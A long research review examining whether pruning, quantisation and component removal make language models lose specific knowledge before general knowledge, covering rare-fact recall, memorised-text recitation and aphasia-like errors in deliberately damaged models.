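In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested whether pruning harms a model's knowledge from training more than its ability to use information in the prompt. They pruned six models with up to 33 billion weights, without retraining them. Their main results are averages over four models from the OPT and LLaMA families, which are now several generations old.

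They used four kinds of task:

- In closed-book questions, the model had to answer from memory.
- In open-book questions, the prompt included a passage containing the answer.
- In overriding questions, the passage gave a made-up answer, and the model had to repeat it instead of the true one.
- In classification tasks, the prompt gave 32 examples, each with four numbers and a label, and the model had to work out the rule and label a new example.

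The table shows how much of each model the researchers could prune with SparseGPT before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book, WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book, TriviaQA | 50% |
| Open-book, NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Overriding | 70% |
| Classification with a linear rule | 60% |
| Classification with a small neural network as the rule | 60% |
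| Classification with a decision tree as the rule | 70% |

Guessing makes performance on some of the classification tasks look more robust than it is. The linear task has two possible labels, so a model that guesses is right half the time. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 76% loses 5% of its raw score but 13% of its score after correcting for chance. Guessing can't explain the results for open-book questions, which the researchers marked like the closed-book ones, by exact match with the correct answer.

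Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs more weights for each additional fact it stores, while a single procedure for using the prompt can serve many tasks. They found a similar pattern in separately trained models of different sizes. An OPT model with 13 billion weights did clearly worse than one with 30 billion on closed-book questions, but even a model with 6.7 billion nearly matched the largest on open-book questions. The smaller models had not been pruned from larger ones, so the pattern seems to depend on how many weights a model has, whether or not it was pruned.

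The comparison provides little evidence about whether models lose specific knowledge before general knowledge, because the answers are equally specific. In one of the researchers' examples, the model has to say who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the answer is Jack Higgins whether the model remembers it or reads it in the prompt.

### Does question answering collapse because facts disappear?

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, studied ten models with between 1.3 and 30 billion weights. They pruned each by 10% to 90%, using SparseGPT, a method that merges layers, and a method that makes each layer narrower. They then fitted a curve to the scores on eight tasks:

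pruned score = original score × *P*₀ × (1 − *r*)^α

where *r* is the share of the model removed, α sets how steeply the score falls, and *P*₀ allows the curve to start above or below the original score.

Question answering scores fell by far the most steeply. Nearly every model's score collapsed once the researchers had removed more than 40% to 50% of the model, and two of the smaller models failed soon after 20%. Reasoning scores declined gently. The researchers also repeated the analysis after briefly retraining the pruned models on Wikipedia articles. The last two columns give the share of the original score that the fitted curves predict when half the model is removed.

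| Tasks | α, no retraining | Score kept, no retraining | Score kept, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 2.42 | 27% | 25% |
| Language modelling | 0.73 | 46% | 62% |
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 82% | 76% |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that pruning harms the retrieval of knowledge more than logical reasoning, but their tests can't establish this. The only question-answering task in the ten-model study was CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the prompt. The model can find the answers there, so a collapse on CoQA doesn't show that it has lost stored facts. Jin and colleagues found that the ability to find answers in the prompt survives fairly heavy pruning, but they used gentler methods that remove individual weights rather than whole layers.

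The format of the tests probably explains part of the contrast. CoQA requires the model to write an answer, while all five reasoning tasks are multiple choice, with two options in two of them and usually four in the other three. Random guessing would therefore score about 35% on average. A LLaMA model with seven billion weights scored 64% before pruning. For this model, the fitted curve predicts a score of 52% when half of the model is removed, which is 82% of the original score but only 59% after both scores are corrected for chance. With 90% removed, the curve predicts 37%, barely better than guessing. Much of the apparent robustness of reasoning therefore comes from the points that guessing alone would earn.

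A further test, on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, added CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice task that provides no passage and so depends more on stored knowledge. Scores on CoQA again stayed steady at first and then collapsed. The fitted curve for CommonsenseQA drops to about half the original score with only 10% of the model removed, then falls slowly. The model may have lost much of its stored knowledge early and kept scoring by guessing, but the curve fits the data too poorly to be sure.

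Other comparisons found that skills suffer more than facts. The pruned Llama model in *UniComp* kept a much larger share of its knowledge score than of its reasoning score. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning is more sensitive than memorised knowledge to the number of bits per weight, possibly because small errors build up over a chain of steps. Errors have less opportunity to build up in a multiple-choice test that requires only the final answer. Whether models lose facts before skills therefore depends on which skills researchers test and how.

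The retraining results are also hard to interpret. Only the language-modelling score improved, and one of its two tests used the same collection of Wikipedia articles as the retraining. The retraining used only 1,000 samples. In a linear network, retraining should favour broad distinctions over fine ones. None of these tasks compares the two, so that prediction remains untested in pruned language models.

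### Rare and common facts

Wu and colleagues compressed each of three models, which had eight or nine billion weights, in 35 ways and tested the 105 compressed versions on two sets of questions about rare and popular facts. The first set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions and measures popularity by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. On PopQA, 104 of the compressed versions kept a larger share of the original model's accuracy on rare facts than on popular ones. On the second set, Head-to-Tail, 82 did.

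The differences on PopQA were small with most kinds of four-bit quantisation but large with pruning. After the researchers removed half of the individual weights, the share of accuracy that models kept on rare facts was 16 to 28 percentage points above their average, while the share they kept on popular facts was 1 to 14 points below it.

Guessing could produce this result even if compression destroys rare and popular facts equally often. PopQA includes questions about people's occupations, and a model that has never heard of a person can still be right if it answers "politician". Suppose a model knows 4% of the rare facts and 40% of the popular ones, and guesses correctly 8% of the time on the rest. Compression then wipes out half of what it knows in each group:

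| Facts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 11.7% | 9.8% | 84% |
| Popular | 44.8% | 26.4% | 59% |

The 25-point gap is about as large as those Wu and colleagues measured. Their results count against the idea that compression erases rare facts while leaving popular ones intact. They don't establish that rare facts are more robust, because the researchers counted any response containing an accepted answer as correct and did not correct for guessing.

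Damage to a particular part of a model can instead affect knowledge of obscure subjects more than knowledge of popular ones. Some recent models store part of what they know in a lookup table with entries for short sequences of tokens. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), reducing the table of a DeepSeek model to one bit per number lowered accuracy by 6.24 percentage points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects, but by only 1.51 points on the most popular quarter. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) describes a similar tendency in a Qwen model, which was more likely to start getting a question wrong if the subject was less popular. Perhaps the rest of the model can supply popular facts without the table.

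The smallest models that Singh and colleagues quantised also lost more of their ability to define rare words than common ones. The researchers tested 429 rare words, such as "pusillanimous", and 100 common ones. The table shows the fall in correct definitions for three of the models at about 2.6 bits per weight, as a share of the original number.

| Model | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
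| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 44% | 12% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 49% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61% | 30% |

Guessing is unlikely to explain this, because the models had to write the definitions themselves. The difference also appeared within the list of rare words, where the Granite model lost 57% of the definitions it had known in the rarest third and 37% in the least rare third. Most models with at least three billion weights lost few of their definitions of rare words.

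Singh and colleagues argue that their results don't conflict with Wu and colleagues' because a word's frequency differs from a subject's popularity. They also found, like Wu and colleagues, that models of eight or nine billion weights were robust. They describe a related pattern from *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025), in which quantisation did the most harm to facts that the original model was least reliable on. Weakly learned knowledge may be the most fragile, but a subject's popularity is only a rough guide to how well a model has learned about it.

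Memorised passages are a very specific kind of knowledge. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models the beginnings of passages from their training data and counted how many they continued word for word. When magnitude pruning removed 20% to 30% of the weights in a model with 2.8 billion, the share of passages continued word for word fell from 1.5% to about 0.5%, while the model's perplexity rose only from 9.3 to 10.0. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads can also reduce recitation while largely preserving general language ability.

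A slight general decline can look like a dramatic loss of memorised text, because the test for recitation is much stricter and requires every token to be right. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time will reproduce a 50-token passage 95% of the time. If its accuracy per token falls to 98%, it will reproduce the passage only 36% of the time. Worse recitation is therefore not clear evidence that specific knowledge fails first.

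### Rare words are not narrow categories

No published study seems to test compressed models on names at different levels of generality, such as "robin", "bird" and "animal". Rarity is a poor substitute for specificity. "Pusillanimous" is a rare word but doesn't name a narrow category, and a rare fact about a politician is not a type of common fact in the way that a robin is a type of bird.

The model-written definitions in Singh and colleagues' study could provide a first test of whether quantisation removes specific knowledge before general knowledge. Before quantisation, the Granite model correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. At about 2.6 bits per weight, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word. It could still put the word in a sentence, but wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". If it had lost only the specific knowledge, it would have given an answer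 like "a kind of song". Singh and colleagues marked definitions only as right or wrong, but they released the full answers, so somebody could count how many of the wrong ones still name the right broad category.

Existing tests of intact models would also be easy to reuse. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* covers 187 everyday categories and 12 broad ones. Running its test on copies of a model pruned to different levels would show which category names the model loses first, provided the scores allow for guessing and for how common each name is.

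### When fluent language goes first

Compression can also destroy a model's general abilities without first going through a stage where only specific knowledge is missing. At about 2.6 bits per weight, three of the builds that Singh and colleagues tested, Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-3B, failed almost completely. The Qwen build produced strings of digits and fragments of different scripts, and its perplexity was 21,797, compared with 9.04 for the original. Phi-3.5 failed on common words as well as rare ones. The researchers could not tell whether these files were faulty or the models can't work at that precision.

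Removing a small part of a model can have equally drastic effects. When Wu and colleagues used a method that deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, a 10% cut raised perplexity to 19 in Llama but to about 36,000 in Qwen. A model with perplexity that high can't produce meaningful text, so its answers to a question about robins can't show whether it retains any knowledge of them.

Such failures are possible because some parts of a model matter to nearly everything it does. LLM.int8(), an early method of quantising large models, rounds most of the numbers in its calculations to eight bits but keeps a few dimensions with unusually large values at 16 bits. Damage concentrated on these dimensions could stop the model from writing fluently without changing most of the weights that store facts.

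Singh and colleagues link the failed builds to a distinction made in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026). In signal degradation, the model still works in the usual way, but rounding errors add noise. In computation collapse, some components stop working and destroy the information in the early layers. Restoring the correct activations partway through the calculation did not bring back the right answers. A gradual blurring of similar concepts could explain why specific knowledge is lost before general knowledge in signal degradation, but there is no reason to expect the same explanation to hold for computation collapse.

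Models can fail in the same way whether or not they lose specific knowledge first. At about three bits per weight, Qwen2.5-3B still wrote fluent English but had lost 47% of its definitions of rare words. The two Phi models had lost no more than 4% of theirs at that precision, but they lost nearly everything at the next lower one.

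## Removing weight components by size or by curvature

Pruning methods usually score weights one at a time, but researchers can also split a weight matrix into components, rank them, and remove the weakest. In the linear network, the weakest modes held the finest distinctions, which suggests that the weakest components of a language model may hold details. Two studies of this kind of removal got opposite results for rare facts. One model recalled rare facts better after researchers removed the smallest components of a single matrix. Another lost rare facts more than common ones after researchers removed components that the model hardly uses on most text.

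### Keeping the largest components of one matrix

Singular value decomposition, which splits the linear network's training data into modes, can also split a weight matrix:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component detects one pattern of input activations, *v*, and responds with one pattern of output, *u*. Its singular value, σ, sets the strength of the response. Adding up only the components with the largest σ gives a low-rank approximation of the matrix. A component with a small σ can still have a large effect on the model's output, because later layers can amplify what the matrix produces.

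Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, approximated one matrix at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. For each set of questions, they tried different layers, both MLP matrices and several amounts of reduction. They chose the best combination using a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest without retraining the model.

The best-known result comes from testing GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on CounterFact, a collection of facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Keeping only 1% of the components of the MLP input matrix in the last layer raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%, while perplexity on ordinary text worsened slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0. Reducing MLP matrices in the early layers did harm, and the benefits began at around layer 20 of 28. Attention matrices could lose many components with little effect either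 way.

The largest improvements were for facts that rarely appeared in GPT-J's training data. That data is public, so the researchers could count how many training examples mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer.

### What the removed components contain

The researchers also did the reverse, keeping only the small components, and looked at questions that GPT-J had got wrong at first but right after the reduction. The full model had mostly answered these with common words such as "the" or "of". With only the small components in that matrix, it gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another language when the correct answer is French.

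This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak components store the details. The small components seem to have favoured answers of the right kind but not the correct answer, and the model could retrieve the detail better without them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the large and small components favoured different answers and that this conflict produced a generic word, though they describe part of the evidence for this as anecdotal.

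Another explanation is that late MLP layers mainly promote common words. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) found that feed-forward layers in small transformers stored generic next-word associations, while attention picked out the answer from the context. If GPT-J works similarly, weakening a late MLP would let through an answer that earlier layers had already retrieved. This fits well with another of Sharma and colleagues' results, that removing a matrix completely could also improve answers, though not as much as replacing it with a low-rank version. If this explanation is right, the facts are stored mostly in parts of the model that the researchers hadn't changed.

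The scoring may have exaggerated the improvement. GPT-J could give only one token per answer on CounterFact, so an answer that began with "the" was marked wrong even if "French" would have come next. Llama 2, which could write up to ten tokens, improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%. But the scoring can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-J gained 14 percentage points on another set of facts where it could write up to ten tokens.

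Ranking components by singular value may not be necessary, because setting the smallest individual weights in late MLP matrices to zero improved GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact in a similar way. The choice of layer seems more reliable, since *Compress to Impress* (2025), a follow-up with a faster search, selected the same matrix in the last layer for these questions.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) offers a different explanation for such gains. Alignment, the further training that makes a model more helpful and less harmful, can worsen some abilities, and removing small components might reverse part of that damage. This wouldn't explain the result for GPT-J, which had only its original training.

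In other parts of a model, small components can be important. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for each token. Perplexity was 1.1 to 3.5 times as high after removing the smallest 20% of the matrix's directions as after removing the same number at random.

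Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, ran the opposite test by deleting the largest 1% of directions from matrices in selected layers of four models. Scores on five reasoning benchmarks fell to between 42% and 89% of their original values. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the deletion lowered scores more than five matched changes in random directions did on average. The largest components matter for reasoning, but these benchmarks can't show whether those components matter less for recalling facts.

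### What curvature measures

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues ranked components by how much the model's predictions depend on them. A model's loss is its penalty for poor predictions, and curvature measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply along some weight directions, because even a small change along them stops the model from reciting the passage. But different passages depend on different directions, so directions that matter only to particular passages look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 for every passage.

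Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this to split the MLP matrices of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the activations entering each matrix. They also recorded the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss would change if the output changed slightly. From these they worked out the main input patterns and the main output patterns. Each component of the matrix links one input pattern, *j*, to one output pattern, *i*, and its approximate curvature is

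score = λᵢ × μⱼ

where μⱼ measures how strong the input pattern is on average and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. In two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, the researchers kept the highest-scoring components that together made up 60% of the total score. They set all the others to zero.

Singular values depend only on the weight matrix, while the curvature score depends on how the model uses the matrix and not on each component's size. The edit can therefore remove a large component if most text hardly uses it. By the formula for the rise in loss, removing a component of size *C* should raise the average loss by about ½λᵢμⱼ*C*², so ranking by curvature alone does not minimize overall damage. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the study on a smaller model, proposes adding *C*² to the score, but it lists only expected results.

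### Recitation, facts, arithmetic and reasoning

The edit raised OLMo-2's perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8, but its effects on different tasks varied enormously.

| Test | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Completing historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
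| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Closed-book questions (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Open-book questions (TriviaQA) | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 101% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Recitation collapsed even under lenient marking. The researchers counted near matches, in which the model got roughly three quarters of the passage right, and found them for only 8.8% of the training passages. Guessing can't explain the good results on reasoning, since the scores on true-or-false expressions went up.

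The results for arithmetic don't fit a simple order from specific to general. Addition is a general skill that applies to new problems, yet it suffered more than the recall of individual facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned as before and correctly set up 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or may need precise components that it uses for little else, but they can't tell which. On either explanation, low curvature shows that a component has a narrow use, not that it contains specific knowledge.

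The edit did the most harm to rarer kinds of fact. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. The researchers ranked the kinds of fact by a measure related to frequency, taken from an earlier OLMo model, so the ranking is approximate. Guessing may also have helped with the cities, because a country's most famous city is often its largest.

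The edit's losses don't have to occur together. BalancedSubnet, a comparison method, uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which weights to remove. It reduced recitation of training passages to 6.0% but left closed-book TriviaQA at 76.6%. However, it left 60% of the quotations intact, and the model often responded to the start of a memorised passage by repeating the word "measure". The method may therefore have learned to block recitation without removing much of what the model had memorised.

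*CrispEdit* (2026) applies the idea to knowledge editing by confining changes to low-curvature directions to preserve general abilities. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that this restriction may protect arithmetic and rare facts less well than reasoning.

### Comparing the two rankings

Merullo and colleagues also tried removing the smallest singular components from OLMo-2. At a similar perplexity, this reduced recitation about as well as the curvature edit did, to 3.0% of training passages and 17.5% of quotations. In a version with one billion weights, the curvature edit worked better on quotations. The model still recited 28% of them, compared with 40% after removal by size. Small singular components can therefore be important for reciting text, even though removing them from GPT-J's last layer helped it recall facts.

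Ranking components by curvature separated memorised text from ordinary text more consistently than ranking them by size. In one late layer, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. The singular components, ranked by size, showed no such steady trend, and in the last layer the largest ones responded more strongly to memorised text. The researchers didn't report how removal by size affected facts, arithmetic or reasoning, so nobody can yet compare the two rankings on those tasks in the same model.

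The opposite results for rare facts are less surprising given how each team chose its settings. Sharma and colleagues searched for the reduction that most improved accuracy, while Merullo and colleagues searched for the layers and thresholds that best suppressed recitation, so neither result shows what removing weak components does in a typical layer.

An experiment with image classifiers suggests how both could be right. Merullo and colleagues trained a model on photographs, a tenth of which had random labels, so that it had to memorise the wrong labels. After the curvature edit, the share of these mislabelled photographs that the model labelled falsely, as it had been trained to, fell from 82% to 3.5%, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The weak components had held specific information, but it was wrong and had been preventing correct answers. In a language model,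 weak components could likewise contain both rare facts and errors that interfere with other rare facts. Removing these components would help or harm depending on whether they held more errors or more facts.

In *Beyond Variance*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) argue that facts depend on directions in which activations vary little but changes strongly affect the loss. This seems to conflict with the finding that facts suffer when only high-curvature components remain, but they compressed activations instead of weights and didn't report results for facts separately. The table shows the share of its original score that Mistral-7B kept when they halved the number of directions.

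| What the researchers kept | Facts (LAMA) | Reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with the most variation | 79% | 83% |
| Directions that matter most to the loss | 93% | 91% |

Taking the loss into account helped with both kinds of task. The difference between factual and reasoning tasks was only a few percentage points either way, much smaller than in the OLMo-2 experiment.

### When weak components hold useful knowledge

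In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) extended the curvature method to small networks, where they could calculate the curvature within each layer without Merullo and colleagues' approximation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. In the first layer, keeping about 45 of the highest-curvature directions preserved nearly all of its accuracy on photographs but less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, no cut-off separated accuracy on photographs from accuracy on the noise.

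Curvature also depends on the text or images used to calculate it. Bernstein and colleagues gave a tenth of the photographs false labels. One late layer separated real from false labels well only when they calculated its curvature from correctly labelled photographs. This suggests that using text about birds to calculate a language model's curvature could rank its weight components differently than using general text would, and so remove different knowledge.

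They also trained small transformers to work out a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. With too few rules to learn from, the transformers eventually memorised them and got worse at new ones. Removing low-curvature components from an MLP reversed about half of that decline, but doing the same to attention in the same layer only made the model worse.

In a simplified linear version of the problem, a useful feature can be so weak that it is indistinguishable from memorised noise in the calculation, so removing the noise also removes the feature. Removing some components is worth this loss when many training labels are wrong, but keeping every component gives the best predictions when few are. Specific knowledge could be lost this way. A robin's red breast, for example, is informative but matters in very little text, so it could be one of these weak features.

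None of these experiments compares narrow with broad categories. Sharma and colleagues came closest by finding that the small components produced a wrong answer of the right kind, but they didn't test whether the model could still name the broader category. Merullo and colleagues' closed-book and open-book questions require equally specific answers, and their task scores come from a single edit strength, so the scores can't show what is lost first.

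Removing low-curvature components should usually erase "robin" before "animal". The components that separate robins from sparrows affect predictions only in text about those birds, while those that separate animals from plants affect far more text. But "dog" appears in far more text than "vertebrate", even though it is a narrower category. If "vertebrate" is erased before "dog", the curvature ranking reflects how often the model uses a distinction more than how broad the distinction is. Merullo and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could test this by editing OLMo-2 at several strengths and asking it separate questions about each category.

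## Lesioned language models given tests for aphasia

If a damaged model misnames a robin, "sparrow" suggests that it has kept the category, while "hammer" suggests that it hasn't. Researchers have long used wrong answers in this way to study aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Several teams have given aphasia tests to language models they deliberately damaged, and they disagree about how closely the models resemble patients. None of them counted how often a model answered "animal" and how often "cat" for a dog, but one team has the data to do so.

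### What a wrong name can show

A person naming a picture of a cat has to recognise the object, recall its meaning, choose the word and put its sounds together. Errors at different steps tend to look different. Answering "dog" suggests trouble choosing between related words, and answering "mat" suggests trouble with sounds.

A wrong name doesn't prove that a person has lost any knowledge, as with the stroke patients whom Rogers and colleagues tested. *Naming and Knowing Revisited* gives the example of a patient who calls a dog a "doll" on one attempt and names it correctly on the next. A model could therefore resemble stroke patients closely without losing knowledge in the order that patients with semantic dementia do.

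In 2022, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to imitate dementia patients with a language model. They damaged different layers of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and called the result GPT-D. According to *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (2024), damaged models of this kind had lower perplexity than intact ones on text containing the language errors typical of dementia. Their predictions were closer to the way patients speak, but perplexity can't show which words or facts a model has lost. A later model of the same type also had lower perplexity than GPT-2 on picture descriptions by young children, so the resemblance wasn't specific to dementia.

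### Adding noise to one layer at a time

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA 1.6, in which one part processes images and a language model with 13 billion weights and 40 layers produces the answers. They gave it the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test, a standard test for aphasia, and asked for one-word answers. The undamaged model named 158 correctly, and the researchers used those for their comparison with patients.

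In each run they damaged a single layer of the language model and left the image processing intact. They chose between 10% and 100% of the layer's units at random and changed every weight associated with those units:

new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)

Here ε is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This damage is severe, because it typically changes a weight more than deleting it (ε = −1) would. Even at the lowest noise level, about 18% of the affected weights change sign. The researchers tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, with 50 random draws of each.

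A trained classifier, which agreed with human experts on 89% of answers, sorted the responses into correct answers and six kinds of error:

- A semantic error is a related word, such as "moth" for a butterfly.
- A formal error is a real word that only sounds similar, such as "buttercup".
- A mixed error is similar in both meaning and sound, such as "dragonfly".
- An unrelated error is a real word with no connection, such as "table".
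- A neologism is an invented word, such as "flitterfly".
- The no-response category covers empty answers, but also descriptions.

The type of error depended on which layer the researchers damaged. Damage to the first ten layers mostly led to no response. Semantic errors were most common after damage to layers 17 to 29, and invented words were most common after heavy damage to the last dozen layers. Damage to later layers also did less harm. Average accuracy was 20% with damage to the first layer and 72% with damage to the last, probably because an early disturbance passes through every later layer.

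The results for the last ten layers are the most relevant to whether specific knowledge is lost before general knowledge. As damage to these layers increased, correct answers were replaced first by semantic errors and then by invented words. In one run, LLaVA answered "corn" to a picture of peas, so it had lost the particular vegetable but not the category. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, because few words in the model's vocabulary are related to peas.

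But few responses belonged to this intermediate stage. Across all runs, only 2.3% of responses were semantic errors, while 27% were non-responses and 21% were invented words. Most of the time, the model produced either the right name or nothing that could count as a name.

### Matching individual patients

Yang and colleagues then compared the model with 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. For each patient, they looked for a run with similar numbers of responses in each of seven categories. They counted a category as matched if the difference was within the range seen when the same patient takes the test twice. They found a run that matched at least six categories for 97.8% of patients, and all seven for 79.5%.

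These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose the best of 200,000 runs for each patient. A single random combination of settings matched six categories for 13% of patients, and the best of five random combinations did so for 35%. When the researchers kept each patient's best combination but took the median result over all 50 random draws, the figure fell from 97.8% to 55.8%. The margins were also wide, allowing the model's count of invented words to differ from a patient's by about 23, although patients produced only 14 on average.

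Very different lesions could match the same patient. One patient's responses matched those of a model with mild noise in 10% of the units in layer 10 and those of a model with stronger noise in 30% of the units in layer 34. A match therefore can't show where a patient's problem lies or what the patient still knows. Yang and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model's outputs correspond to the patient's.

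Most of the patients who didn't match often made formal errors, saying a word that sounds like the intended one. Among patients who made mainly this kind of error, it accounted for about 38% of responses on average, but the model's rate didn't exceed about 8% in any layer. LLaVA learned from text and images, so little in its training would lead it to confuse words that sound alike.

### Whether the same pictures are difficult

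A damaged model could make each kind of error as often as patients do, but on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, using repeated naming sessions from 88 patients. For each kind of response, they ranked the 175 pictures by how often patients gave that kind of response and by how often the damaged LLaVA did, then correlated the two rankings. They also split invented words into those that resemble the right word and those that don't.

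| Response | Correlation between patients and model |
|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Mixed error | 0.41 |
| Invented word resembling the right one | 0.35 |
| Semantic error | 0.32 |
| Formal error | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Invented word not resembling the right one | 0.08 (not significant) |

This is better evidence than the matching of individual patients, because the model's figures are averages over all the lesions rather than the best match among many. The researchers predicted that formal errors and the second kind of invented word would not match, since both depend on the sounds of words. They made no firm prediction about invented words that resemble the right one, and these matched even though they too seem to involve sounds. The division between meaning and sound is therefore less clear than the theory suggests.

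The agreement could come partly from how common the words are. "Stethoscope" and "microscope", both rare words, were among the hardest for the patients and were also hard for the model. But apart from no response, the most common error on a picture was never the same for the patients and the model. For a stethoscope, patients most often produced a distorted version of the word, while the model most often named something related.

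#### Uncertainty and depth

The follow-up also measured the model's confidence in each answer by calculating how evenly probability was spread among the ten most likely first tokens. This measure, called flatness, is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability and 1 when all ten are equally likely. Flatness averaged 0.27 when correct answers dominated, 0.39 for semantic errors, 0.59 for unrelated words, and 0.75 and 0.83 for the two kinds of invented word.

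So the model tended to confuse related things when it was slightly less certain than usual, and to produce unrelated or invented words when it was much less certain. This fits Rogers and colleagues' explanation of semantic dementia, in which slight blurring leads people to confuse only similar things.

The errors appeared in the same order along the flatness scale whether the damage was in early, middle or late layers, but how far a given amount of noise pushed the model along the scale depended on the layer. Damage to early and late layers may therefore produce different errors largely because early damage is more severe, not because each layer plays a different role in naming.

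#### Four more models

Yang and colleagues damaged four smaller models in the same way: one version of LLaVA, two of Molmo, and Qwen2-VL, each with about seven billion weights. When pictures were ranked by how often they were named correctly, the models' rankings correlated with the patients' at 0.21 to 0.27. The researchers treat this as evidence that the match isn't peculiar to one model.

That evidence is weak, because they reported only the highest correlation among thousands of settings for each model. With 175 pictures, correlations between unrelated rankings typically fall within about 0.08 of zero, but the highest of 1,000 independent correlations would be about 0.25. The settings were not fully independent, so the highest correlation expected by chance would be somewhat lower. However, the reported significance levels do not account for the number of settings tried.

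The smaller models made different kinds of errors from those in the original experiment. Semantic errors made up no more than 0.01% of their responses, and three of the four models mostly produced unrelated words. Their size wasn't the reason, because the original 13-billion-weight model also produced mostly unrelated words when the researchers ran it with the different software they had used for the smaller models. Until somebody explains this difference, the progression from semantic errors to invented words can only be treated as a finding about one model run with one program.

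### Symptoms unlike those of patients

Other researchers have damaged text-only models and looked for recognised types of aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that damaging particular components can reproduce these types. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll and colleagues test this claim more strictly by comparing all the symptoms of damaged models with those of patients.

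The study used five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about one billion weights. Each lesion set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. The models then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which tests comprehension, repetition and connected writing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which of 21 symptoms each answer showed. It also marked 6,000 speech samples from the AphasiaBank research collection, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

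| Symptom | Human samples | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The models' lower rates for some symptoms are unsurprising because the averages include undamaged models and lesions that had almost no effect. The mix of symptoms is more informative. Trouble finding words, one of the most common problems in aphasia, was nearly absent in the models, but they got stuck in loops four times as often as people did. This may be partly because the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next token, which encourages repetition.

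Patients' symptoms also cluster in a way that the models' rarely did. In a smaller set of texts marked by human experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human samples, but only three pairs did in the model samples. Of the 306 human samples, 50 fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model samples did.

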